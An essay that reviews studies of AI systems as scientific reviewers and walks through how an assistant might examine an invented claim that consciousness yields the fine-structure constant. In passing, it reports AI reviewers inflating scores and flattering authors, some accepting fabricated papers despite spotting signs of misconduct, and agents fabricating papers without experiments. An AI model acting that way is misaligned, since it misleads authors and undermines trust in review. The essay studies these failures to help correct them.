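AI reviewers, at least those of 2025, score weak papers far too high. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) tested nine open-weight models as reviewers of machine-learning and other papers that already had human scores. The models' average scores ranged from 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, while most human scores fell between 3 and 7. Akella and colleagues say the models score papers 3 to 5 points too high, but the average errors in their full-text results are smaller, at 2.1 to 3.4 points.

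For papers that human reviewers had rated 3 or lower, the models were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on average, but for papers rated 7 or higher they were off by only 0.6 to 1.0. A reviewer who gave every paper an 8 without reading it would produce much the same pattern, so the smaller error on highly rated papers doesn't show that the models are good at recognising strong work.

Akella and colleagues then gave two of the models detailed instructions on how to use the scale and more room to reason. The average error fell from 1.9 to 1.1 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2.8 to 1.8 for Qwen3-Next, mostly because weak papers got lower scores. But the models did not agree any more with humans about which papers were better, which matches the earlier results for stricter prompts.

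A much larger survey found the same reluctance to give low marks. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) contacted scientists who had written 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, and 26 language models proposed hypotheses to explain it without seeing the paper's own. Each scientist then rated five of these hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

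The researchers gave three AI judges the same instructions and scale as the scientists. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any question, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation (0.35² ≈ 0.12). The scientists gave poor ideas very low ratings, but the judges rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores widened the spread by only 0.33 points on a scale from 1 to 9. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a research tool that runs on o4-mini, so models from late 2026 may do better. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' own ratings did better than these judges.

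A judge that disagrees with scientists isn't necessarily wrong. The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and they gave a hypothesis's probability about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty. An ideal judge of radical work would sometimes disagree with them too, but not by rating almost every idea as fairly good.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, cite an extreme case, a test in which agents fabricated papers without running any experiments. Some AI review systems accepted up to 82% of these papers, and some AI reviewers noticed signs of misconduct but still gave a score high enough for acceptance.

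### What looks novel to a model?

Bao and colleagues also had two of their judges rate the novelty of the authors' own hypotheses and the AI-generated ones, based only on the puzzle and its background. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' ratings did not support this preference. This discrepancy should concern anyone who develops a theory with one chatbot and asks another how original it is.

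The judges could hardly tell which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more novel. When they scored the hypotheses separately, they did about as well as chance, often because both got nearly the same score. When they compared the two directly, they agreed with the scientist 53% to 61% of the time, but their choices changed when the researchers rephrased the question without changing its meaning.

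AI reviewers differ widely in how readily they call a paper novel. *PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI reviewing systems with human reviewers on 600 machine-learning papers. Of the statements about originality in the human reviews, 62% called the work novel, compared with 83% for a system called SEA and 41% for DeepReview, the only system that searched the literature. Another 35% of DeepReview's statements were classed as unclear. These percentages are rough, because only 42% of the passages that the study's software picked out as claims about novelty were really such claims.

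Loc and colleagues checked reviewers' claims about novelty against earlier papers and found better support for "novel" than for "not novel", whether the reviewer was human or AI. This is partly because a search that finds no similar paper supports a claim of novelty, while a claim that the work is old needs a specific predecessor. An author who gives new names to familiar ideas makes that predecessor harder to find. An assistant that searches only for the author's terms may therefore report that a manuscript is original when only its vocabulary is new.

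In the same study, human reviewers found more of the serious flaws in papers that the conferences rejected than in those they accepted, while the AI systems found about as many in both groups. But the comparison favoured the human reviewers, because the conferences had used their reviews in deciding which papers to accept.

### Lower scores for disruptive work

Models can be too generous on average and still score disruptive papers lower than others. Akella and colleagues linked a subset of the papers in their study to later citation data, and found that humans and gpt-oss-120b both tended to give lower scores to more disruptive papers. The correlation between score and disruption index was −0.09 for humans and −0.21 for the model. The model's correlation was stronger but still weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation in its scores.

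Nobody checked which of the disruptive papers were right, so some may have deserved their lower scores. A paper can reach the top of the index with a handful of citations and an obscure reference list, as the fourth row of the table of invented cases shows. The finding also seems to conflict with Huang's finding of no relationship between human scores and disruption, but the two studies used different measures and different papers.

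The same model's scores had a correlation of 0.21 with citations over five years, compared with 0.14 for the human scores. The model may have detected merit that the human reviewers missed, but it may also have recognised some of the successful papers from its training text. Papers with five years of citations were old enough to be in that text, along with later papers that praised them.

Akella and colleagues also report that the models' scores rose slightly with measures of both novelty and conventionality, while human scores fell with both. This is hard to interpret because a low value on the usual version of the novelty measure indicates an unusual combination. If they used that version, the human reviewers tended to favour unusual combinations and the models familiar ones.

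A small grant study cited by Liu and colleagues, Machado (2026), supports the same conclusion. Among 139 Austrian research proposals, human evaluators were more likely to select those that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not. The comparison again favoured the human evaluators, because people also supplied the novelty ratings. These evaluators seem to have liked novelty, unlike those at the medical school, so human grant reviewers don't share one consistent bias.

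Models also seldom suggest that an expected effect is absent. In Bao and colleagues' study, only 0.8% of papers proposed such a null hypothesis, but every model did so far less often. No model proposed one for 90.6% of the papers that did. Null hypotheses can matter a great deal to a framework. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and did not find it. Einstein's theory later did without the ether. An assistant that rarely considers that an effect might not exist could overlook this kind of challenge, although Bao and colleagues tested what models propose, not how they judge a null result in a finished manuscript.

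### Likelihood and hindsight

A model's written verdict is not the only way to learn what it makes of a hypothesis. Because a language model predicts text, researchers can measure how strongly it expects each piece of a hypothesis after reading the background. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, tried this on 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines. For each paper they took the published hypothesis and 15 incorrect alternatives, and calculated the average surprise

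*S = −(1/n) × Σ log p*

where *n* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the hypothesis and *p* is the probability that the model gave to each one. The hypothesis with the lowest *S* ranked first.

This method ranked the published hypothesis first for 33% of papers, averaged over seven open-weight models. The researchers also asked GPT-5 to read all 16 hypotheses and rank the best five, and it put the published one first for 17% of papers. Random guessing would do so for 6%. A variant of the method reached 53% with a very small model, but that was the best of 14 combinations, and Rajwal and colleagues caution against relying on it.

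This result doesn't show that a model's probabilities contain information missing from its verdicts, because the researchers never compared the two for the same model. They couldn't have done so for GPT-5, because OpenAI doesn't release the necessary probabilities. Experts had also written the published hypotheses, which would have been easier to predict if they were more fluent than the alternatives.

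Likelihood seems a particularly poor way to judge radical work. A model assigns higher likelihood to sentences that resemble its training text, so it will tend to assign a low likelihood to a theory that breaks with the existing literature. In 1905, a sentence about how light moves through the ether would have been easier to predict than one that called the ether superfluous. The hypotheses in this test came from ordinary papers, where agreement with earlier work is usually a good sign.

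Models are hard to test on real revolutions because of hindsight. A current model will recognise Einstein's 1905 paper, and its training text shows that physicists accepted it. Rajwal and colleagues reduced a similar problem by using papers from 2024 or later, and their best results came from models whose training text ended in December 2023. The equivalent for a historic breakthrough is a model trained only on earlier text. A model trained on text up to 1904 could evaluate Einstein's paper as a physicist of the time might have.

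The comparison would also need papers from the same years that proposed new foundations for physics and turned out to be wrong, since a model that rated every paper highly would rate Einstein's highly too. A model that ranked papers at random would place a breakthrough above nine failed rivals one time in ten, and would do so for three separate breakthroughs one time in a thousand. The training text would need careful cleaning, because a modern preface to an old book can reveal which theories succeeded. If the model failed, it might be because it had too little text to learn physics from, rather than because it was too conservative.

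### Authors who write for AI reviewers

The preferences of AI reviewers may also influence which research people attempt. Liu and colleagues explore this with a mathematical model in which authors do either exploratory work or work designed for acceptance, and reviewers either check papers carefully or rely on cheap signs of quality. People and AI systems can both do any of these. The advantage to an author of working for acceptance is

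*α + βy*

where *y* is the share of reviews that rely on cheap signs. The advantage to a reviewer of relying on them is

*γ + κx*

where *x* is the share of authors who work for acceptance. If β and κ are positive, each group's shortcut makes the other's more attractive. More superficial reviewing rewards papers written to please, and a flood of such papers leaves less time for careful reviewing.

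If α = −2, β = 5, γ = −3 and κ = 5, authors do better with exploratory work as long as fewer than 40% of reviews are superficial, and reviewers do better by checking carefully as long as fewer than 60% of authors work for acceptance. A field that starts with 20% superficial reviews and 30% of authors working for acceptance will move towards exploration and careful checking. Under the same rules, a field that starts with 60% and 70% will move towards working for acceptance and superficial reviewing. Liu and colleagues conclude that a temporary effort, such as audits or payments for careful reviewing, could have a lasting effect if it moved a field from one path to the other.

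The model contains no data on how authors respond to AI review, so we can't use it to tell which path any field is on. But its assumption about authors is plausible. Someone deciding whether to spend three years on a new theory will reasonably consider how reviewers are likely to receive it, and a machine-learning paper with familiar experiments takes much less time.

### Generous to an author, conservative in a competition

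AI reviewers appear to be both too generous and too conservative, and which matters more depends on how people use the scores. An author who uploads a manuscript sees only one score. If the assistant behaves like the models Akella and colleagues tested, that score will probably be around 8 out of 10 whether or not the work is sound, and the author may mistake it for encouragement.

Selective conferences and funders compare submissions by score, so raising every score by three points changes nothing, but a slight tendency to rank disruptive work lower can change which ones are accepted. Suppose that a conference accepts the top 30% of papers, that scores and disruption both follow a bell curve, and that their correlation is −0.21, as for gpt-oss-120b. A paper two standard deviations more disruptive than average would have about a 17% chance of acceptance. That chance would be about 24% with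 the human reviewers' correlation of −0.09, and 30% with no correlation.

The evidence for generosity is much stronger than the evidence for conservatism. Several studies with different designs found inflated scores, while the lower ranking of disruptive papers rests mainly on a weak correlation in one study of 2025 models. The two problems also need different remedies. An assistant can correct for generosity by comparing its score with the scores it gives to other manuscripts, including some known to be bad. That would not help a sound radical manuscript that the assistant ranks too low. A conference could let such work in by accepting more papers, but if its acceptance rate rose from 30% to 40%, most of the extra places would go to ordinary papers.

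## How should an assistant examine such a manuscript?

It helps an author to learn which claim fails, how the assistant found out and what would repair it. A score helps much less, especially if a bad manuscript would have scored about as high. To give this feedback, an assistant can follow the steps below in order. It first establishes what the author claims, then tests the most important claim, and only then reaches a verdict.

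| Step | Failure it guards against | Support for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the claims without the author's adjectives | Scoring the tone | Experiments show that tone changes scores, but nobody has tested this remedy |
| Sort them into definitions, known results, new testable claims and interpretation | Crediting the theory with results it borrowed | Argument |
| Find the claim on which the rest depends | Spending the review on side issues | Argument |
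| Check that established results survive where they hold | Missing evidence the author never mentions | Argument from the history of science |
| Try the cheapest decisive test | Debating a theory that a calculator can refute | Experiments show that models find more errors when told what to check |
| Search for prior work | Mistaking new names for new ideas | Experiments on machine-learning papers |
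| Have a fresh instance argue each side | Deferring to the author | Experiments show the deference, but nobody has tested arguing both sides |
| Report | Giving a verdict the author can't check | Argument |

Nobody seems to have tested the procedure as a whole. The experiments that support individual steps used ordinary papers or general questions, so their results may not carry over to manuscripts that claim paradigm shifts.

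### The claims without the adjectives

Suppose an author uploads a paper with this invented abstract: "We present the first complete derivation of the fine-structure constant from the structure of conscious experience. Our revolutionary result, 1/α = 4π³ + π² + π, agrees with experiment to better than one part in 100,000 and establishes awareness as the true foundation of physics."

According to the paper, awareness has three levels, called sensation, selfhood and shared world, which correspond to spaces of one, two and three dimensions. Each level contributes a power of π. The author counts the third level four times because experience takes place in four-dimensional spacetime. The author developed the theory with a chatbot and attached a Lean file.

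Without "complete", "revolutionary" and "true", the abstract and the theory come down to four claims.

| Plain claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Awareness has three levels, with one, two and three dimensions. | Definition |
| The measured value of 1/α is about 137.036. | Known result |
| The three levels imply that 1/α = 4π³ + π² + π. | New and testable |
| Physics rests on consciousness. | Interpretation |

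The assistant should drop adjectives but keep any "may" that the author means, or it will hold a careful author to a claim they never made.

Each kind of claim needs a different response. A definition can be unclear or useless, but it can't be false. The assistant can look up a known result and shouldn't credit the new theory for it. It can leave the interpretation for later, since the paper's only argument for it is the formula.

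### The claim that carries the rest

To find the central claim, the assistant can delete each claim in turn and see what remains. Without the interpretation, the paper would still have a formula for α, which would be a major result if it were right. But deleting the step from the three levels to the formula would leave only an account of awareness and an unrelated piece of arithmetic. The paper therefore depends on the claim that the three levels lead to this formula and no other.

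The factor of 4 makes that doubtful. If experience takes place in spacetime, the factor could apply to every level, which gives 176.07. Leaving it out gives 44.02, and applying it only to the second level gives 73.63. The author's reason for the factor supports these choices about as well as it supports the manuscript's, but only the manuscript's choice gives a result close to the measured value.

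An assistant can test this by presenting the definitions of the three levels in a new conversation, without the formula or the name of the constant, and asking what number they imply. Including the name would let the model recall that 1/α is about 137 instead of deriving it. If the model can't get a number, or gets several, the definitions probably don't determine one. But the model may have failed to follow the theory, so the assistant should then ask the author for the missing step.

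### Old results and a one-minute test

A new theory should reproduce the results the old one got right. This author proposes no new equations for light or electrons, so the existing theory's successes would carry over if the number were correct. But this formula, like the golden-ratio formula, gives the same value at every energy, while the measured value changes with energy. The author could reply that the formula gives only the low-energy value and that the standard equations describe how it changes at higher energies. That reply would be reasonable, so the objection is serious but doesn't rule out the formula.

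A test is decisive if the theory cannot survive one of its possible outcomes. The cheapest one here needs only a calculator:

*4π³ + π² + π = 137.036304*

*measured 1/α = 137.035999177, uncertain by about 0.00000002*

The gap is 0.000305, about 14,000 times the uncertainty, so the formula can't be exact. The abstract describes the agreement accurately, but physicists know the constant about 60,000 times more precisely than one part in 100,000. An assistant that only confirmed the author's comparison would not have found that the formula fails at that precision.

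The author may answer that the formula is a first approximation and that a small correction will close the gap. Physicists often use approximations, but the theory has to determine the correction before anyone compares the result with the measurement. In 1929, the astronomer Arthur Eddington argued by pure deduction that 1/α was exactly 136. When measurements pointed to 137, he revised his argument to add one.

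### How easily a formula matches five digits

The match may still look too close to be luck. Suppose that somebody tries a million formulas, none of which means anything, and that their values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000. On such a scale, a range's share of the formulas depends on the ratio between its ends. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.908, and the range within one part in 100,000 of the target, on either side, has a width of 0.00002. The expected number of matches is

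*1,000,000 × 0.00002 / 6.908 ≈ 2.9*

The chance of at least one match is about 94%. A correct theory would match for certain, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.94, or about 1.06. The match is therefore almost no evidence for the theory. The author's formula is closer than one part in 100,000, with an error of 2.2 parts in a million, but a million meaningless formulas would include one that close about 47% of the time. Even if nobody could measure the later digits, the match would only about double the odds that the theory is right, from 1:999 to roughly 1:470.

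A computer can easily try a million formulas. *Surprises in numerical expressions of physical constants* (2016) counts 14³ × 7², or about 134,000, possible formulas for a single type of expression. It discusses 6π⁵, about 1836.12, which is very close to the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's. Better measurements put that ratio at 1836.15.

Matching more digits doesn't necessarily make a formula more credible. In *The fine structure constant and numerical alchemy*, Dattoli (2010) built a formula from only π and the number 137 that reproduced every digit of α measured at the time. Dattoli acknowledges that it has no physical motivation. An author who starts with 137 already has most of the answer and can use the rest of the formula to supply the remaining digits.

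An assistant that can run code can estimate how surprising a match is by searching for formulas that match nearby numbers. *Numerical search for a fundamental theory* measures a formula's complexity by how many elementary functions it contains, and compares the simplest formula for a measured constant with the simplest ones for nearby values. For one constant, the Weinberg angle, a formula as simple as the one found would arise by chance only about 1.7% of the time. The paper still says this may be a coincidence, and that only a better measurement could settle the question. If most numbers near 137.036 have formulas as simple as the author's, the match needs no explanation.

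The assistant should also ask how many formulas the author and the chatbot tried, because the finished paper will contain only the one that worked. Someone who wrote down a single formula before looking up α deserves far more credit than someone who searched for weeks.

Sometimes a formula without a theory turns out to be right. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found one for the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen gives off:

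*λ = 364.56 × n² / (n² − 4) nanometres*

Balmer's formula gives the four visible wavelengths of hydrogen when *n* = 3, 4, 5 and 6. Nobody could explain the formula until Niels Bohr's model of the atom in 1913. But its one adjustable number fitted four measurements, and *n* = 7 gave a further wavelength, 397 nanometres, that Balmer had not used to find the formula. The invented author has fitted one measurement and predicted nothing else. An assistant should therefore ask what other quantity the three levels determine.

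### What a Lean file certifies

The author's Lean file defines a quantity called "alphaInverse" as 4π³ + π² + π and proves that it lies within 0.001 of 137.036. Lean accepts the proof because the arithmetic is correct. But apart from the quantity's name, the file contains nothing about awareness or electromagnetism, so the proof does not support the manuscript's claims about either.

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls a proof formal if it has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the rules of logic. This removes almost all doubt about whether the conclusion follows. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, notes that Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the statement someone meant to prove.

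Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, shows how small the difference can be between a theorem and a faulty formal version of it. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

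A correct proof of a different theorem is harder to notice. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results, but in about 38 cases, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" could easily assume that it covers the main result.

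An assistant can check most of this in order:

- Read the formal statement and every definition it uses, and compare them with the paper.
- Compile the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because code from an unknown source can damage a computer.
- List the axioms behind the theorem. Lean's three standard ones are harmless, and Sutherland found only those in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An entry called "sorryAx" means that part of the proof is missing.
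- Use Lean's comparator tool to confirm that the code proves a statement that somebody trustworthy has written in a separate file, and have several independent checkers verify the proof.

This author put the formula into a definition instead of assuming it as an axiom. Lean's axiom list doesn't include definitions, so somebody has to read them to find the assumption.

For a new theory, writing and checking the formal statement may be most of the work. The Lean and Mathlib communities already had a vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but no library contains a vetted definition of awareness. Even established mathematics can be hard to state. A formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked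 them all carefully.

A better Lean file could state the three levels as explicit assumptions and derive the formula from them. This would answer the objection about the factor of 4, provided that the assumptions didn't already contain the factor in another form. But the proof would still not show that the assumptions are true of the world, and the measurement would still refute the conclusion.

### Searching for earlier work

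An assistant should search the literature before it comments on originality. The blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* reports that Gemini 3.0 described a physics paper written with GPT as a breakthrough, then immediately reversed its assessment when the blogger pointed out earlier work. The blogger considers models very good at finding such work, especially for someone who doesn't know the right keywords. So it makes sense to ask a model for the closest earlier papers instead of asking whether the idea is new.

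*OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works this way. A language model first extracts the paper's main task and up to three claimed contributions, and describes the task in the field's general terms, without names the author invented. It then writes 6 to 12 search queries, including paraphrases. In one example, these returned 2,328 results, which the system filtered to 73 papers. The model then compares each claimed contribution with the full text of the relevant papers. If it decides an earlier paper contains the same idea, it must quote both papers, and software checks that the quotations are real. Without verified quotations, the system withdraws the objection.

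This protects authors from invented predecessors, but the system will miss some real ones. Its other main verdict, "cannot refute", means only that the search found no conflicting paper. Its index lacks many non-English papers and very recent preprints, and it can't reliably tell whether two formulas are equivalent. If someone else had published 4π³ + π² + π with a different explanation of its origin, the system could easily overlook it. Zhang and colleagues have run it on more than 500 conference submissions, but have not yet reported how often its verdicts agree with experts'.

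Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond “Not Novel Enough”*, tested a similar system against human reviewers on 182 submissions to ICLR 2025. The system agreed with the human reviewer about novelty 75.3% of the time, while two human reviewers agreed with each other 62.8% of the time. With a basic prompt, the model agreed with the human reviewer only 24.7% of the time. Agreement rose to 71.5% when the prompt told the model to check the author's account of earlier work independently and compare each contribution with the closest earlier paper. The study tested these instructions together, so the gain can't be credited to independent checking alone.

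The comparison with human reviewers probably overstates the system's performance. Afzal and colleagues designed the prompt after studying reviews of the same 182 papers. The system ran on GPT-4.1, which also summarized the human reviews and judged the agreement. When three doctoral students compared the assessments, they preferred the system's to a human reviewer's 36% of the time and called 41% of the comparisons ties.

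Two of the system's weaknesses matter particularly for revolutionary claims. It was more favourable than the human reviewer in 16.3% of cases and less favourable in 3.0%. Its search also relied heavily on the authors' own citations. Keyword search alone found only about a third of the ten most relevant papers that the full system selected. If an author cites nobody, as outsiders sometimes do, the search therefore loses its most useful source of papers. Afzal and colleagues also warn that the system might miss paradigm-shifting work that an expert would recognise.

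For the invented manuscript, the assistant should search for the numerical value and earlier attempts to derive α from pure numbers, as well as for "levels of awareness". It will find many fringe papers that reach about 137 from other principles. These papers are evidence that the number is easy to reach, though the customised ChatGPT that Collins and colleagues tested treated such papers as support for one another.

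### A fresh instance on each side

An assistant that has discussed a theory with its author for weeks is a poor judge of it. The best-known advice for this situation is *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), by the blogger eggsyntax. It recommends that authors give a document with their key evidence to a leading model with which they haven't discussed the idea, with memory and personalisation switched off. The suggested prompt doesn't say who wrote the document and asks whether the work is valid and new, whether the mathematics contains errors, and how probable each of several hypotheses about the project is.

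In eggsyntax's procedure, authors decide how much weight to give the answer before they see it, which makes a disappointing answer harder to dismiss. eggsyntax also advises them not to show the criticism to the chatbot that helped build the theory, since the chatbot may talk them out of accepting it. This is advice rather than an experimental result, but it fits what happened to Allan Brooks.

The prompt doesn't guarantee a critical answer. A commenter tried it on an essay about ageing that he had called "crank-flavored". Gemini 2.5 Pro praised the essay as excellent and insightful, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 2 out of 10 for novelty because researchers had studied the idea for decades.

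It may help for the assistant to request the strongest case for the manuscript in one new conversation and the strongest case against it in another. Someone who asks only "is this right?" may get the answer they seem to want, but asking a model to find the flaw removes that pressure to agree. The experiments on false theorems give this some support, since one of the weaker models could disprove most of the statements when asked to.

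A model can write persuasively for any position, so the assistant should ignore how convincing each case sounds and collect the points that someone can check. The case against the invented manuscript might include the 0.000305 gap. The case for it might point out that α has no units. α is therefore the same number in every system of units, and a pure formula could in principle explain it, whereas no pure formula could explain the speed of light, which is a different number in miles and in kilometres. This is a fair point, and it answers one bad objection to the manuscript. If both instances accept the factor of 4 without comment, the assistant has learned little, because two instances of one model tend to miss the same things.

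If an idea survives this check, eggsyntax advises its author to state a specific quantitative hypothesis, publicly record what it predicts, run the experiment, and then write up the shortest version they can. One commenter objected that plenty of good science doesn't fit this pattern, such as work that explains existing results more simply or leaves the experiment to others. The objection is right, and an assistant shouldn't reject a theoretical paper for having no experiment. In reply, eggsyntax largely agreed but feared that people with worthless theories would use the exception as an excuse. The commenter suggested asking instead whether the author knows the state of the art, a test that suits theoretical work better.

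Another commenter doubted that anyone who needed such advice could be doing real research with a language model. But eggsyntax thought this went too far, because although most claimed breakthroughs of this kind are not real, nobody can rule out in advance that some are. The mathematical results of 2026 have since proved eggsyntax right.

### The report to the author

After these steps, the assistant could send the author a report like this one.

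| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Probability that it is correct | Below 1 in 10,000. The formula misses the measured value by about 14,000 times the uncertainty. |
| Probability that it is new | About 20% for the formula, because people have combined powers of π in search of this number for decades. About 80% for the account of the three levels. |
| Probability that it would be important if correct | About 95%. No accepted theory predicts this constant. |
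| Strongest objection | The definitions don't lead to the formula. With the factor of 4 on every level, the same reasoning gives 176.07. |
| What would change the verdict | A derivation that uses no measured value of α and agrees with every measured digit, or that also predicts a second constant. |
| Not checked | Literature in languages other than English, and whether the three levels are a good description of awareness. |

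The assistant shouldn't combine the three probabilities into one score, because they measure different things. The average of roughly 0% for correctness, 80% for the novelty of the account and 95% for importance is 58%, which an author could take as mild encouragement. The estimates are rough judgements, so each one needs a reason that the author can dispute. The assistant should also state which parts it has "not checked", because an author may otherwise assume that it has examined and approved everything it doesn't mention.

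A flattering assistant might instead have told the same author, "This is a remarkable synthesis. Agreement to five digits can hardly be a coincidence, and you should submit it to a leading journal." A dismissive one might have written, "This is numerology. Consciousness has nothing to do with particle physics, and theories developed with chatbots are always wrong."

The dismissive reply reaches the right verdict, but for bad reasons. Its second sentence denies the author's thesis without arguing against it, and AI-assisted mathematics has disproved the claim about chatbots. The same reasons would have justified rejecting Balmer's formula as numerology. The reply gives the author nothing to check, and they may well go back to the chatbot that endorses the theory, which can easily explain away a rude answer.

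A calibrated reply could be short: "Your formula gives 137.03630, but the measured value is 137.03600, and the measurement uncertainty is far smaller than the difference. I also can't get the factor of 4 from your definitions. Can you derive it without using the measured value?" The author can easily check the first sentence. If the theory has a real idea in it, the question gives the author a chance to show it.

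If the author returns a day later with an extra term that brings the formula to 137.035999, the assistant should ask where the term came from. If the definitions of the three levels require it, the theory has become considerably more interesting. If the author or the chatbot searched for something equal to 0.000305, they have only added to the number of formulas they tried.

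## How can calibrated scepticism be tested?

An assistant that gives revolutionary manuscripts low scores may simply score every manuscript low. To find out whether its scepticism is useful, a tester also has to give it sound manuscripts and see whether it treats them differently.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, asked 12 models whether the experiments in 1,099 machine-learning proposals could properly test their hypotheses. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved an average of 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. With a prompt that told them to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong, they approved 36% and 20%. Approvals fell sharply for both groups, but the gap between them narrowed slightly, from 18 percentage points to 16. Claude Opus 4.6 improved under the strict prompt, with its gap growing from 25 points to 39. GPT-5.4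 had the widest gap under the ordinary prompt (39 points). Under the strict prompt it rejected every proposal, so a test that used only unsound proposals would have ranked it first.

### Crossing soundness with framing

Matched rewrites show whether a reviewer responds to tone. To find out whether tone also hides errors, a tester can prepare four versions of each manuscript. The tester takes a sound manuscript, makes a copy with a fatal error, and writes each in a plain style and a bold style. The reviewer scores each version in a separate conversation. The table shows invented average scores out of ten.

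| | Plain | Bold | Effect of bold framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| Unsound | 4.5 | 6.0 | +1.5 |
| Discrimination (sound minus unsound) | 1.5 | 0.5 | |

Bold framing raises scores by 1.0 on average and shrinks the gap between sound and flawed papers from 1.5 to 0.5. The smaller gap is the more serious problem, and an experiment on sound papers alone would have missed it, finding only a 0.5 increase in scores. This reviewer also gives a modest author with a correct theory the same 6.0 as a boastful author with a wrong one.

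Suppose a stricter prompt now lowers every score by 1.4 points, about as much as it did for the conference papers described earlier. The sound versions now score 4.6 (plain) and 5.1 (bold), and the unsound ones score 3.1 (plain) and 4.6 (bold). With an approval threshold of 5.5, the reviewer approved three of the four versions before the change and approves none after it. But the framing effect is still 1.0, and discrimination is still 1.5 for plain manuscripts and 0.5 for bold ones.

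Researchers have already used similar designs. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave models the same description of a study's methods with statistics that were either plausible or impossible for that study, and tested both versions under different kinds of framing. Because the description didn't change, models could not use its style to tell which statistics were impossible. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) crossed fallacious and sound comments with labels about who had written them, and found that the labels biased people more than models.

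The bold version must not make a different claim. *RIGOURATE* (2026) counts a claim as overstated when its wording goes beyond the evidence, so a careless bold rewrite can make a sound manuscript unsound. In Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, there were 48 sentences out of 58 for which most annotators agreed that removing a hedge had strengthened the claim. It seems safest to keep the central claims word for word, vary only the text around them, such as the announcement of a revolution or the comparison with Einstein, and have people check the result.

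### What to measure

SP and SB are the average scores for the plain and bold versions of sound manuscripts, and UP and UB are the same averages for unsound manuscripts. The last column shows the results for a hypothetical reviewer that gives every manuscript a score of 1 out of 10 and a zero probability of being right.

| Measure | Formula | Reviewer that rejects everything |
|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | ½ × [(SB − SP) + (UB − UP)] | 0 (perfect) |
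| Discrimination | SP − UP for plain versions, SB − UB for bold ones | 0 (none) |
| AUROC | P(sound scores higher) + ½ × P(tie) | 0.5 (chance) |
| Brier score | average of (p − o)² | the share of manuscripts that are sound |
| False endorsement rate | unsound manuscripts approved / all unsound | 0% (perfect) |
| False dismissal rate | sound manuscripts rejected / all sound | 100% (worst possible) |

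AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen sound manuscript scores higher than a randomly chosen unsound one, with ties counted as half. Unlike a difference in points, it doesn't depend on how much of the scale a reviewer uses. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores with the conference's decisions and found an AUROC of 0.71, which means Sonnet would rank a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 71% of the time.

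The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability the assistant gave that each manuscript is sound and the outcome, which is 1 if it is sound and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If only one manuscript in 1,000 is sound, an assistant that always answers 0% scores 0.001, which is almost perfect. Testers should therefore include many sound manuscripts and tell the assistant what share are sound. Otherwise, an assistant that correctly starts from the real base rate will look far too pessimistic. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 justifies a probability of about 9% when one manuscript in 1,000 is sound, but 99% when half are.

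A small framing effect does not by itself show that a reviewer's scepticism is calibrated, because a reviewer that hardly responds to the text will also show a small effect. Chen and colleagues had seven models judge whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The models kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, such as changes of format or word order. But they changed it after only 31.9% of edits that made a claim broader or stronger, and after 21% of edits that removed a hedge.

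A test should also show whether framing makes a reviewer worse at telling manuscripts apart or just easier to please. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, separated these effects for 14 models that judged answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. They used two measures from signal detection theory:

*d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)*

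*c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of correct answers rejected)]*

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means the judge accepts answers more readily. When a plausible explanation accompanied each answer, the models rejected about 30% of wrong answers instead of 42%, and about 13% of correct answers instead of 23%. On average, c fell by about 0.4 while d′ hardly changed. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so it barely reflected the rise in wrong answers accepted.

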